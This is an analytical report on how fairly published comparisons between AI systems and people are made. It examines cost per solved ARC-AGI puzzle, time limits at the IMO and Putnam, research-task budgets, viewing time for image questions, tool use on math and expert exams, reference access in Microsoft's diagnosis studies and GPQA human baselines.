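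The preview also had more practice than human participants, who have usually seen at most a few examples. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which are separate from the test puzzles but of the same kind. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it is unknown how much the training helped.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released to the public in April 2025, four months after the December result, scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, which was tuned for chat and products, was not directly trained on ARC puzzles, and had less test-time compute. Because so much changed at once, the smaller computing budget can't explain the whole drop in score, but customers could not buy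 the version tested in December.

At high effort, the released o3 often timed out or returned nothing. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30% of the full set if missing answers count as wrong. The 82% looks close to the December score, but the puzzles that came back first were the easier ones. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. When the medium and high settings solved the same puzzles, the high setting used more tokens.

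### Dollars per solved puzzle

People solve these puzzles for modest pay. In December 2024, ARC Prize put its cost at roughly $5 per task. H-ARC paid $10 for attempting five puzzles, plus a possible $1 bonus, which came to a little over $3 per solved puzzle. The leaderboard copied by Green Flag Digital lists the human panel at $17 per task. These figures differ partly because they include different payments. For ARC-AGI-2, participants got $115 to $150 for showing up, plus $5 per solved task.

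A fair comparison must divide the AI's cost per task by its score, because the developer also pays for failures. The December 2025 figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article on the release of GPT-5.2, and the last AI figure comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
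| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | $35 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5,200 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 | about $50 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.65 | $13 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | about $0.02 |
| – | Human panel | 98% | $17 | $17 |

When o3 passed the average crowd worker, each puzzle it solved cost about seven times ARC Prize's $5 figure for a person at the smaller computing budget, and about a thousand times that figure at the larger one. A year later, the best model cost two to three times the $5 figure, which was less than the panel's $17. By the summer of 2026, a person cost more than 200 times as much as DeepSeek's small model.

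OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents the first year of this decline as a 390-fold reduction in the cost of matching the o3 preview. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point exaggerates the progress. The last 12 points of the o3 preview's larger run were so expensive that almost any later system would look cheap beside it. The smaller run is a fairer starting point. Measured from there, the cost still fell more than a thousandfold in 19 months, from $26 to two cents, while the score rose from 75.7% to 89.0%.

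### ARC-AGI-2 and the four human scores

ARC Prize introduced a harder version of the benchmark in March 2025, and the released o3 scored under 3% on it. People did not find the new puzzles easier than the old ones, although the human panel's 100% on the leaderboard could give the impression that they found them slightly easier.

To build ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize brought 407 people to a conference room in San Diego for 90-minute sessions. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, and a task qualified if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. If a task had several test grids, solving one was enough. The 100% human score follows from this rule. Each participant attempted about 33 grids from a pool of 1,848, so nobody took the whole test.

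A typical participant's performance is harder to establish, and the published figures range widely. ARC Prize has reported that people solved 75% of the test grids they attempted, but that average includes the large public training set, which is easier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* uses an average of 60%. On the 120 tasks that decide the leaderboard, ARC Prize's chart shows that about 4.8 of every nine or ten people who tried a task solved it, or roughly half.

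| Human figure | What it describes | When AI scores on the leaderboard passed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Average on the leaderboard's own tasks | December 2025, with GPT-5.2 at 52.9% |
| 60% | Average test-taker, as commonly reported | By March 2026, with several systems |
| 75% | Average over all test grids, including easier ones | By March 2026, with Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% |
| 100% | Every task solved by at least two people | Not by late November 2026; the best score was 95.8% |

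According to The Decoder, Poetiq was the first to pass the 60% figure. The company builds software around other developers' models, and its system scored 75% with GPT-5.2, but ARC Prize had not yet confirmed this score on its semi-private tasks. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not carry over to real problems.

The figure of about 50% is the most defensible for a comparison with an average participant, since it comes from the tasks on which the AI systems were scored. It probably understates what those people could have done, because they were paid $5 for each success in a fixed 90 minutes, so it made sense to skip anything that looked hard. On the other hand, ARC Prize dropped more than 300 tasks that fewer than two people had solved, which raised the human average on the rest. The 100% figure describes what the participants solved collectively, so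 it is closer to the pooled score of the eight FrontierMath teams than to any one person's ability. Comparing a single model with it understates how well the model does against individual people.

This time GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold cheaply, scoring 52.9% at $1.90 a task. That is about $3.60 per solved task, less than the $5 participants received for each one, excluding their attendance fee. The leaderboard on 6 January 2026 also listed two systems with similar scores that cost far more per task: GPT-5.2 Pro, with 54.2% at $15.72, and a Poetiq system, with 54.0% at $30.57.

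Higher scores soon became cheap too. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% at $13.62 a task in February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% for $1.87 in April, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the 84.6% for $0.25 in August, a 54-fold fall in cost since February. ARC Prize's *Results*, its table of recent scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November, and at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, just above the best member of the original human panel.

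### What a small budget can do

ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in which every team's program must work within the same tight computing limits. Differences between entries therefore can't be explained by budget. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries between March and November 2025. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 a task, and the runner-up scored 16.5%.

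The released o3 had scored 2.9% in April at $2.52 a task, more than twelve times NVARC's cost per task. NVARC's program was built for these puzzles, while o3 was a general product, and the two faced different hidden tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank their reasoning ability. They do show how much specialised engineering can raise a benchmark score at low cost. The same was true a year earlier. When ARC Prize announced the o3 results, it mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle programs could score 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, between o3's two scores.

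By the turn of the year, general models had overtaken the contest entries at similar prices. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% for $0.23 a task. All of these scores were still well below the average participant's.

### Does an expensive crossing count?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that record results may be little evidence of what AI can do economically. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete. METR expresses task length as the time a human would need, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by the horizon's length, which gives something like an hourly wage.

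Human engineers in METR's data cost about $120 an hour, and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each AI model has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, and on longer tasks the hourly cost climbs steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate. Ord compared such results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical, and predicted that real use would fall further behind the records.

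Some of these hourly costs are probably overestimates. Ord warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI costs from the prices of the older o1. The method also divides a spending limit by a task length, and the limit must cover the longest and most expensive successes. At listed prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, around 1% of what the engineer would charge.

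Epoch AI replied that Ord's analysis could not show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper over time, because every model in it was among the best when it came out. Developers reduce the cost by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on better hardware. On the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

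The ARC figures support Ord on the larger o3 run. At $5,200 for a puzzle that a person solves for $5, it was too expensive to be practical, and the model that customers received four months later scored far lower. But the figures don't suggest that such a gap lasts, since about a year after the announcement a better score cost less than the human panel. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of o3's smaller-budget score would have fallen 13- to 38-fold in the 19 months after December 2024, but it fell more than a thousandfold. On ARC-AGI-2, there was no initial expensive phase, at least by the standard of the average participant.

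The price of solving puzzles may still be a poor guide to the price of general ability. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the output of larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. ARC Prize's results lend this some support. In September 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to the two-cent model, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, four points behind OpenAI's GPT-6. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive games scored partly on the number of actions taken, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and DeepSeek's model scored 3.26%.

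## How do time limits change who comes out ahead?

Exams and contests usually limit time rather than computing or money. An equal time limit can still favor one side, because many copies of a program can work at once, and people and programs differ in how much they gain from each additional hour. An AI can lead under a short limit and fall behind people on the same task under a longer one.

### What fits into an exam session

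The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for students under 20, has two 4.5-hour sessions with three problems each. A student who divides the time evenly has 90 minutes per problem. Contestants work alone with pen and paper and write full proofs, which earn up to 7 points per problem and 42 in total.

Under the same time limit, a program can run a separate copy on each problem from the start of a session. Each of the six problems then gets the full 4.5 hours, for a total of 27 hours of work, compared with the nine hours a student has across both sessions. With a hundred copies per problem, the total is 2,700 hours.

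Extra copies speed up only the work that they can share. Suppose a proof takes s hours of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before, plus w hours of trying out separate ideas. With n copies it takes

s + w/n

hours by the clock. If s is 3 and w is 300, one copy needs 303 hours and a hundred copies need six, but even a million copies need slightly more than three.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the speed of teams of copies with that of a single copy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. A team of five finished 5.6 times as fast as a single copy, so it cannot simply have divided up the single copy's work. Doubling the team to ten raised the speedup only to 5.9 times. The team of ten got the best score, 93.6%, about three points above the best single copy, but it cost more.

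A time limit restricts everything a student can do, but for a program it mainly restricts the longest chain of steps. How much else the program can do depends on the developer's budget.

### 2024: a silver medal in three days

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six IMO problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. According to DeepMind's announcement, which Willison quotes, people first translated the problems by hand into a formal language that a computer can check. After that, the systems needed only minutes for one of the problems, but as long as three days for the rest.

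Going by those times, only the problem solved within minutes certainly fits into an exam session. It was worth 7 points, and a bronze medal that year required 16. The systems took days to reach their silver-level score of 28, so the extra time inflates the comparison with students by up to 21 points.

Long searches suited AlphaProof because it wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. It could keep trying for days without risk of submitting a wrong proof, whereas students have to check their own arguments. But Lean also made part of the job harder, because a Lean proof can't have gaps, while human graders let students skip routine steps.

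Nobody has tested how IMO contestants would score if given three days, but the mathematician Terence Tao has suggested that format changes of this kind could lift students from below bronze to gold.

### 2025: the same sessions, with undisclosed computing

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal, with general language models that read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five of the 641 contestants got full marks, so the models matched the lowest-scoring gold medallists but not the best ones.

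| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Parallel reasoning | No details; credited more test-time compute in general terms | Several possible solutions explored at once and combined |
| Preparation for the contest | Training on selected mathematical data | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and general hints in the instructions |
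| Grading | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | The IMO's own graders |

OpenAI said it followed the same rules as the contestants, and both companies did so on time and tools. AFP (2025) contrasted Google's 4.5 hours with the two to three days of the year before. In a chat forum for Lean users, Xu (2025) took the two reports to mean that OpenAI's model had used both sessions and Google's only one. If so, Gemini needed half of the students' total time, which a program can do by working on all six problems at once. Xu added that this did not show how much computing went into either result.

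The AI companies that tested models on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) matched the length of the exam, but outsiders cannot tell how much computing the models did in that time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing was used, whether humans had helped or whether the results could be reproduced. The Decoder also reported criticism of OpenAI for not disclosing its model's design, training data or costs.

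Google's hints were general advice on how to approach olympiad problems, which contestants also absorb over years from coaches and past papers. But contestants may not bring a collection of solutions into the exam, so the model had an aid they lacked if it could consult Google's collection during the test.

Noam Brown of OpenAI said that o1 had thought for seconds and the new model thought for hours. His colleague Alexander Wei compared benchmarks by how long the best people need for one problem, and estimated about ten minutes for the AIME and about 100 minutes for the IMO. Models had thus become able to reason usefully throughout a session of several hours, which earlier ones could not do.

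### How hard were the 2025 problems?

The drop from days to hours in AI systems' time on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems over one year may not be due to better AI alone, because the problems also changed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes this point using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 marks the hardest problems.

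| 2025 problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Solved by the two models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An IMO normally has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. This one had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other year had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50. In May, Gemini Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. Five of the IMO problems were therefore no harder than what AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved, so none fell in the range where the models might have shown something new.

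The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40. AlphaProof needed days and the 2025 models needed hours, but some of this apparent gain in speed comes from the 2025 exam being easier. The newer models had no chance to match AlphaProof's best result because the 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

The easiest problem concerns straight lines that must cover a triangular pattern of points. A person can see that one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, while both models used paragraphs of algebra to prove it. No publicly available model solved the problem when outsiders tried them. Epoch AI guesses that the experimental models needed more thinking time to work around their weak spatial intuition. If so, a model could use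 extra time to make up for a skill that students have and still get the same score.

Epoch AI saw progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, as a student does, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Reliability matters more on a proof-based exam than on one with numerical answers, because no program can check a proof in ordinary language with certainty.

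### What a deadline costs a program

The time limit affected how many problems an AI system solved on the December 2025 Putnam, an exam for undergraduates in North America with twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor sent the start-up the problems as each session began. Its program, AxiomProver, wrote proofs in Lean without human help. It solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

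Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the program took 110 minutes on the first problem, 185 on the second and 165 on the third, a total of 460 minutes. A student has 180 minutes for all six morning problems. A program can do more work in a given period because it works on several problems at the same time.

AxiomProver took 185 minutes on the second problem, five more than the morning session lasts. Axiom counted every proof finished by 4 p.m. Pacific time, when the second session ended, so AxiomProver could keep working on a morning problem after the students had handed in their papers. If it started when the session did, it finished this proof too late under the students' rules, and its score under the same time limits would be at most seven of twelve.

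### 2026: full marks, under several kinds of limit

At the IMO in July 2026, seven of 666 contestants got all 42 points, and a gold medal took 29. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that within days the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had also scored full marks. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit by a fixed deadline, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human intervention. The article does not state how long the companies had, so they may have had more time than the students. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, as the lightest of a family of three, which suggests that the company did not need its largest model.

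Other developers and users tested models on their own terms:

| System | Points | Limit | Attempts | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A fixed deadline | One official entry | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Claude Opus 5, tested by Anthropic | 42 | 256,000 tokens per solution | Four per problem, all judged correct | Three AI models; human experts for one solution per problem |
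| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Cline | 42 | None stated | Best of several on each problem | Two AI models, with a third for disagreements |
| Claude Fable 5, tested by Cline | 41 | None stated | Best of several on each problem | As above |

An exam would limit time, but Anthropic limited the length of the model's output. This makes the test easier to repeat, because a model's speed depends on the hardware and on how many customers are using it, while its token count does not. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, 256,000 tokens take about 85 minutes. Three problems in a row would then take about four and a quarter hours, just within a student's session, and three copies working at once would finish in under an hour and a half. At half that speed, one copy would run out of time, but three copies would still finish within the session.

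Anthropic restarted any attempt that ran out of tokens, with the model set to think less, and one of the 24 solutions needed a restart. A student who runs out of time does not get a second attempt. The effect on the total is small, since the other 23 solutions fitted the limit and all three AI judges accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, but human experts also marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

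Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) is less strict. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, let eight models try the problems several times and kept each model's best result on each problem. Best-of-k scoring like this inflates the totals and matters most for models near a threshold. The small open model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, so a single unlucky attempt could have kept it from gold. Qwen 3.6 35B had the lowest score, 16 points, the same as the median contestant.

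The tests also produced different scores for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four leading systems, including Kimi K3, and reported 42 points for each. Cline reported only 35 for Kimi K3, although it kept the best of several attempts. Either score would have won gold. The seven-point difference must come from the set-up, the grading or chance, and the published totals do not show how much each contributed.

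By 2026, extra time no longer explained the medal, because Opus 5 solved every problem in all four attempts with an amount of reasoning that could plausibly fit into the sessions. The exam has also become too easy to show how far the best systems are ahead of the best students, since the maximum score is 42. Only the time or money needed for a perfect score could still distinguish them, and most announcements omit both.

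### Research tasks: ahead after two hours, behind after 32

The IMO has never tested how people would perform with a longer time limit. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, tested this for research engineers. It compared them with AI models, now long obsolete, at several time budgets, and the side that scored higher at the shortest budget scored lower at the longest.

The benchmark has seven tasks from machine-learning research, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. Participants start from a working but mediocre solution and try to improve it. On most tasks they can run a scoring program whenever they like. The starting solution scores 0 and METR's own good solution scores 1. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%. The AI agents, built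 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, worked in the same environments.

| Total time per task | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the score of the best agent |

The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. In the task on graphics processors, an agent using o1-preview wrote code that ran faster than any of the experts' code. People spend part of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and setting up their experiments, and this work improves their results only later.

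The longer budgets were totals over separate attempts. The human figure for 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts, and the agents' figure is the best of many shorter runs. Both sides therefore benefited from best-of-k scoring, and since most tasks provided a scoring program, they could usually have identified their best solution themselves. However, a person could build on earlier findings throughout an eight-hour attempt, while an agent that restarted every hour or so had to rediscover them. This difference probably explains much of the reversal.

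The AI systems' fourfold lead at two hours probably overstates their advantage. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour score was recorded a quarter of the way through a longer job. Experts given only two hours would presumably have looked for quick improvements first. The eight-hour result does not have this problem, because the experts knew that limit from the start.

Newer models gain much more from long runs than earlier agents did. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on ProgramBench, where a model gets a finished program and its manual and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The model worked in five successive episodes of up to a million tokens, each continuing from the code left by the last. It passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth, so the later episodes more than halved its failures. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8,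 rose from 80% to 90%. Anthropic compared only models on these tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether experts would still overtake an agent after 32 hours.

### Picture questions: from 80 milliseconds to no limit

For questions about images, the relevant time limit can be a fraction of a second. The study of viewing conditions by Kang and colleagues separated the effect of time from the effect of knowing what to look for. The 100 participants in its main online experiment had these average scores:

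| | Image shown for 80 milliseconds | Image shown for as long as the person liked |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

More time added about 9 points when people did not yet know the question and about 12 when they did. Knowing the question added less than 2 points when people only glimpsed the picture and about 5 when they had no time limit. The gain from a glimpse was small because 80 milliseconds is too short to move the eyes to the right place. On one question about matching a caption to a picture, one of six people was right after a glimpse, while all five who knew the question and took their time were right. The effect varied between benchmarks and reached 24 points on RealWorldQA, a set of everyday scenes.

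Six AI models beat even the people who saw the question first and had no time limit. These models included the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, as well as Qwen2.5-3B, a small, weak open model from an earlier generation. Another seven models beat people only in the glimpse condition, and their scores were close enough to the human scores that viewing time decided who came out ahead.

Most of these questions had only two possible answers, which might have hidden or exaggerated the effect. Kang and colleagues therefore gave another 33 people 192 of the questions with their original answer options (up to five per question). Human accuracy fell by 16–21 points, but the gap between the easiest and hardest viewing conditions stayed about the same, at 16.7 points compared with 14.4 before.

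Readers of benchmark papers usually cannot correct for viewing time because the papers almost never state it. Of the 101 papers the study audited, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues treat these omissions as gaps in the records, since the original tests may have been careful, but the missing details can change a comparison. The published human score on Winoground, a caption-matching benchmark, is 89.5%, close to the 87.5% they measured with the question shown first and no time limit. On MMVP, a benchmark of pairs of similar images, the published human score is 95.7%, 13 points above their best condition, even though it required people to get both questions in a pair right.

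For future comparisons, they recommend showing the question first and setting no fixed viewing time, because this is closest to how most models are tested. They do not regard performance under these conditions as the limit of human ability, since more time does not help someone who needs to zoom in.

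## What difference do tools and reference materials make?

Students who sit the AIME may not use a calculator, but developers often let a language model write a program, run it and read the output before it answers the same questions. In some medical studies, doctors have to make a diagnosis without the textbooks they would use at work. An aid that only one side has can change both the score and what the test measures.

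### What a tool lets a model do

With code execution, a model can do long calculations by running a program, which won't make a slip after hundreds of cases. Web search supplies facts the model lacks or gets wrong, and occasionally a worked solution to the question itself. A proof checker lets the model discard failed proofs and keep trying, as AlphaProof did with Lean.

The last question on the first AIME paper of 2025 shows how much a tool can change the task. Questions get harder through the paper, so the last one is normally among the most difficult. Candidates must count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, and give the last three digits of the count.

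A solution on paper starts from the fact that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Since 2,187 is a multiple of 9, the three cubes must add up to a multiple of 9 too. So either all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is and the other two cubes leave remainders of 1 and 8.

If exactly one number is a multiple of 3, it can be in any of 3 positions and have any of 243 values. One of the other numbers can then have any of 486 values, which leaves exactly one value for the last number, though showing this takes some number theory. This gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples. If all three are multiples of 3, dividing them by 3 leads to a smaller problem of the same kind, which gives another 531,441 triples. The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735.

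A program can find the answer without any of this reasoning. Three nested loops run through all 387,420,489 triples, test each sum and count the successes, which takes a few seconds in a fast programming language. A model has to understand the question to write the loops, but it doesn't have to know anything about the remainders of cubes. The student and the model both answer 735, but only the student's answer is evidence of skill in number theory. Many other AIME questions, especially in geometry, are harder to solve by trying every case.

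Giving both sides the same tool doesn't always make a comparison equal. Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that people are meant to solve by writing a program. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, imagine a person who thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, and a model that thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in one hour and the person in two and a half, although the model was slower at the mathematics. They also suggest that models sometimes try out strategies in code where a person would work out the right one. They offer both ideas as conjectures to explain why models did better than expected on the harder problems.

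### The same model with and without tools

Several developers have published scores for the same model with and without tools. The figures below come from OpenAI's and Google's announcements of their models. On the AIME, the models with tools could run code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields, they could also search the web.

| Model | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2025, with code | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code |
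|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 88.9% | 98.4% | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 92.7% | 99.5% | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 94.6% | 99.6% | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 95.0% | 100% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 100% | – | 34.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | – | – | 44.4% | 51.4% |

Running code eliminated about six in every seven of o3's errors on the AIME. The gain was a modest 9.5 points, or about three of the year's 30 questions, because o3 was already near the top without tools. When it announced these scores, OpenAI warned readers not to compare the results with code to those of models without tools. The same warning applies to comparisons with students, because only the "no tools" scores match the exam rules. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score without tools, so code could not raise it further.

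On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains from tools were generally larger in later models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, rose from 40% to 53% with tools. Part of the increase in these gains since o3 may come from better search tools, and each company used its own. Comparing one model's score with tools to another's score without them can be very misleading. For example, o3 with tools scored the same as GPT-5 without them, and Gemini 3 Pro with tools scored higher than its successor without them.

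Search, unlike code, also carries the risk that a model may find a page discussing the answer, because the questions are public. Google blocked a list of sites when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of this made a model appear to pass human experts, because the benchmark's makers published no human score. If someone measures one, the choice between models' scores with and without tools will depend on whether the experts may use reference materials.

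### Doctors with and without their textbooks

In medicine, researchers have measured how much reference materials help the people in the comparison. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A participant starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and then names a disease. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* puts the number of cases at 304 and describes the system as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The panel consists of several AI agents that run on an ordinary language model.

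Using OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% when set to maximise accuracy. The physicians averaged 20%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they were 21 American and British generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They therefore had to recognise unusual diseases from memory. Even a language model working without reference materials has been trained on far more medical writing than any generalist can remember.

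*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a second study, which appeared in Science in October 2026. This time some of the physicians could look things up. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives generalists' scores with and without that help.

| Study of the journal's cases | What the physicians could consult | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
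|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | Nothing | 20% | 80–85.5% | 60–65.5 |
| 2026 paper | Nothing | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| 2026 paper | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% | 47 |

In the 2026 paper, physicians with references scored 36% and those without scored 22%, a difference of 14 points. Comparing the 36% with the 20% from the first study gives 16 points, but this is a worse guide to the effect of references because physicians without them also scored two points higher in the 2026 paper, which could be due to chance or to a different mix of doctors. References raised the physicians' accuracy by nearly two thirds and closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap between them and the AI. This assumes that the physicians with references were otherwise about as good as those without.

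The AI system had also changed. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both newer than o3, and that stronger underlying models accounted for much of the system's performance. But the 83% falls between the two 2025 scores, so a better model can't explain why the gap between doctors and AI narrowed.

The restriction on references clearly inflated the AI's lead in the 2025 comparison, but it can't account for most of the difference. Other unequal conditions also contribute to the 47-point gap. IT之家 points out that hospitals usually refer cases this hard to specialists or to teams from several departments, and the study included no such specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that the cases were simulated. MAI-DxO imitates a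 team, while the humans in the comparison were generalists. The study supports the claim that the system beats generalists at cases they would normally refer, but it can't show that AI outperforms the specialists who would receive them, because nobody tested those specialists under the same conditions.

The choice of cases matters about as much as access to textbooks. On more typical cases, drawn from the records of American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The gap was 33 points, compared with 47 on the journal's cases with references allowed. Most of the change comes from the physicians, who scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases, while the AI scored three points lower.

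Even on these cases the physicians were wrong more than half the time, perhaps partly because a text simulation didn't let them see and examine the patient, as they could in an emergency department. Microsoft says the AI needed fewer tests than the physicians, so extra testing doesn't seem to explain its better results. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

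### The human scores on GPQA

GPQA, the source of the doctoral-level science questions on which o1 outscored OpenAI's experts, has several human baselines. The baselines differ in who took the test, what help the test-takers had and how the questions were chosen.

Rein and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2023, hired people who held or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry. One expert wrote a four-option question, a second tried to answer it, the writer revised it, and a third tried the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it. The researchers estimated that the work paid about $95 an hour on average, with bonuses for correct answers.

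Experts in the field of the question answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding errors they later recognised. People from other fields scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They had unlimited time, spent more than half an hour on an average question and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. Internet access did not bring good scientists up to expert level outside their own field, but the result doesn't show how much the web would add to an expert's score. The generalists in the Microsoft study, who already had medical training, gained 14 points from looking things up.

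The researchers chose GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, using the same people's answers. They largely kept questions that the experts had got right and most of the others had got wrong. On these questions the original experts scored about 81% and the people from other fields about 22%, which is below the rate for guessing. The selection raised the first score and lowered the second, so neither is a good estimate of how new participants would score.

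OpenAI avoided that bias by testing its own recruits, who had doctorates. They scored 69.7%, which is the source of the commonly quoted 70%. But OpenAI did not publish how much time it gave them, what it paid them or whether they could look anything up.

| People tested | Resources | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | Training in the field, bonuses for correct answers | About 81%, raised by the selection |
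| Skilled people from other fields | The web without AI assistants, no time limit | About 22%, lowered by the selection |
| OpenAI's recruits | A doctorate; other conditions undisclosed | 69.7% |

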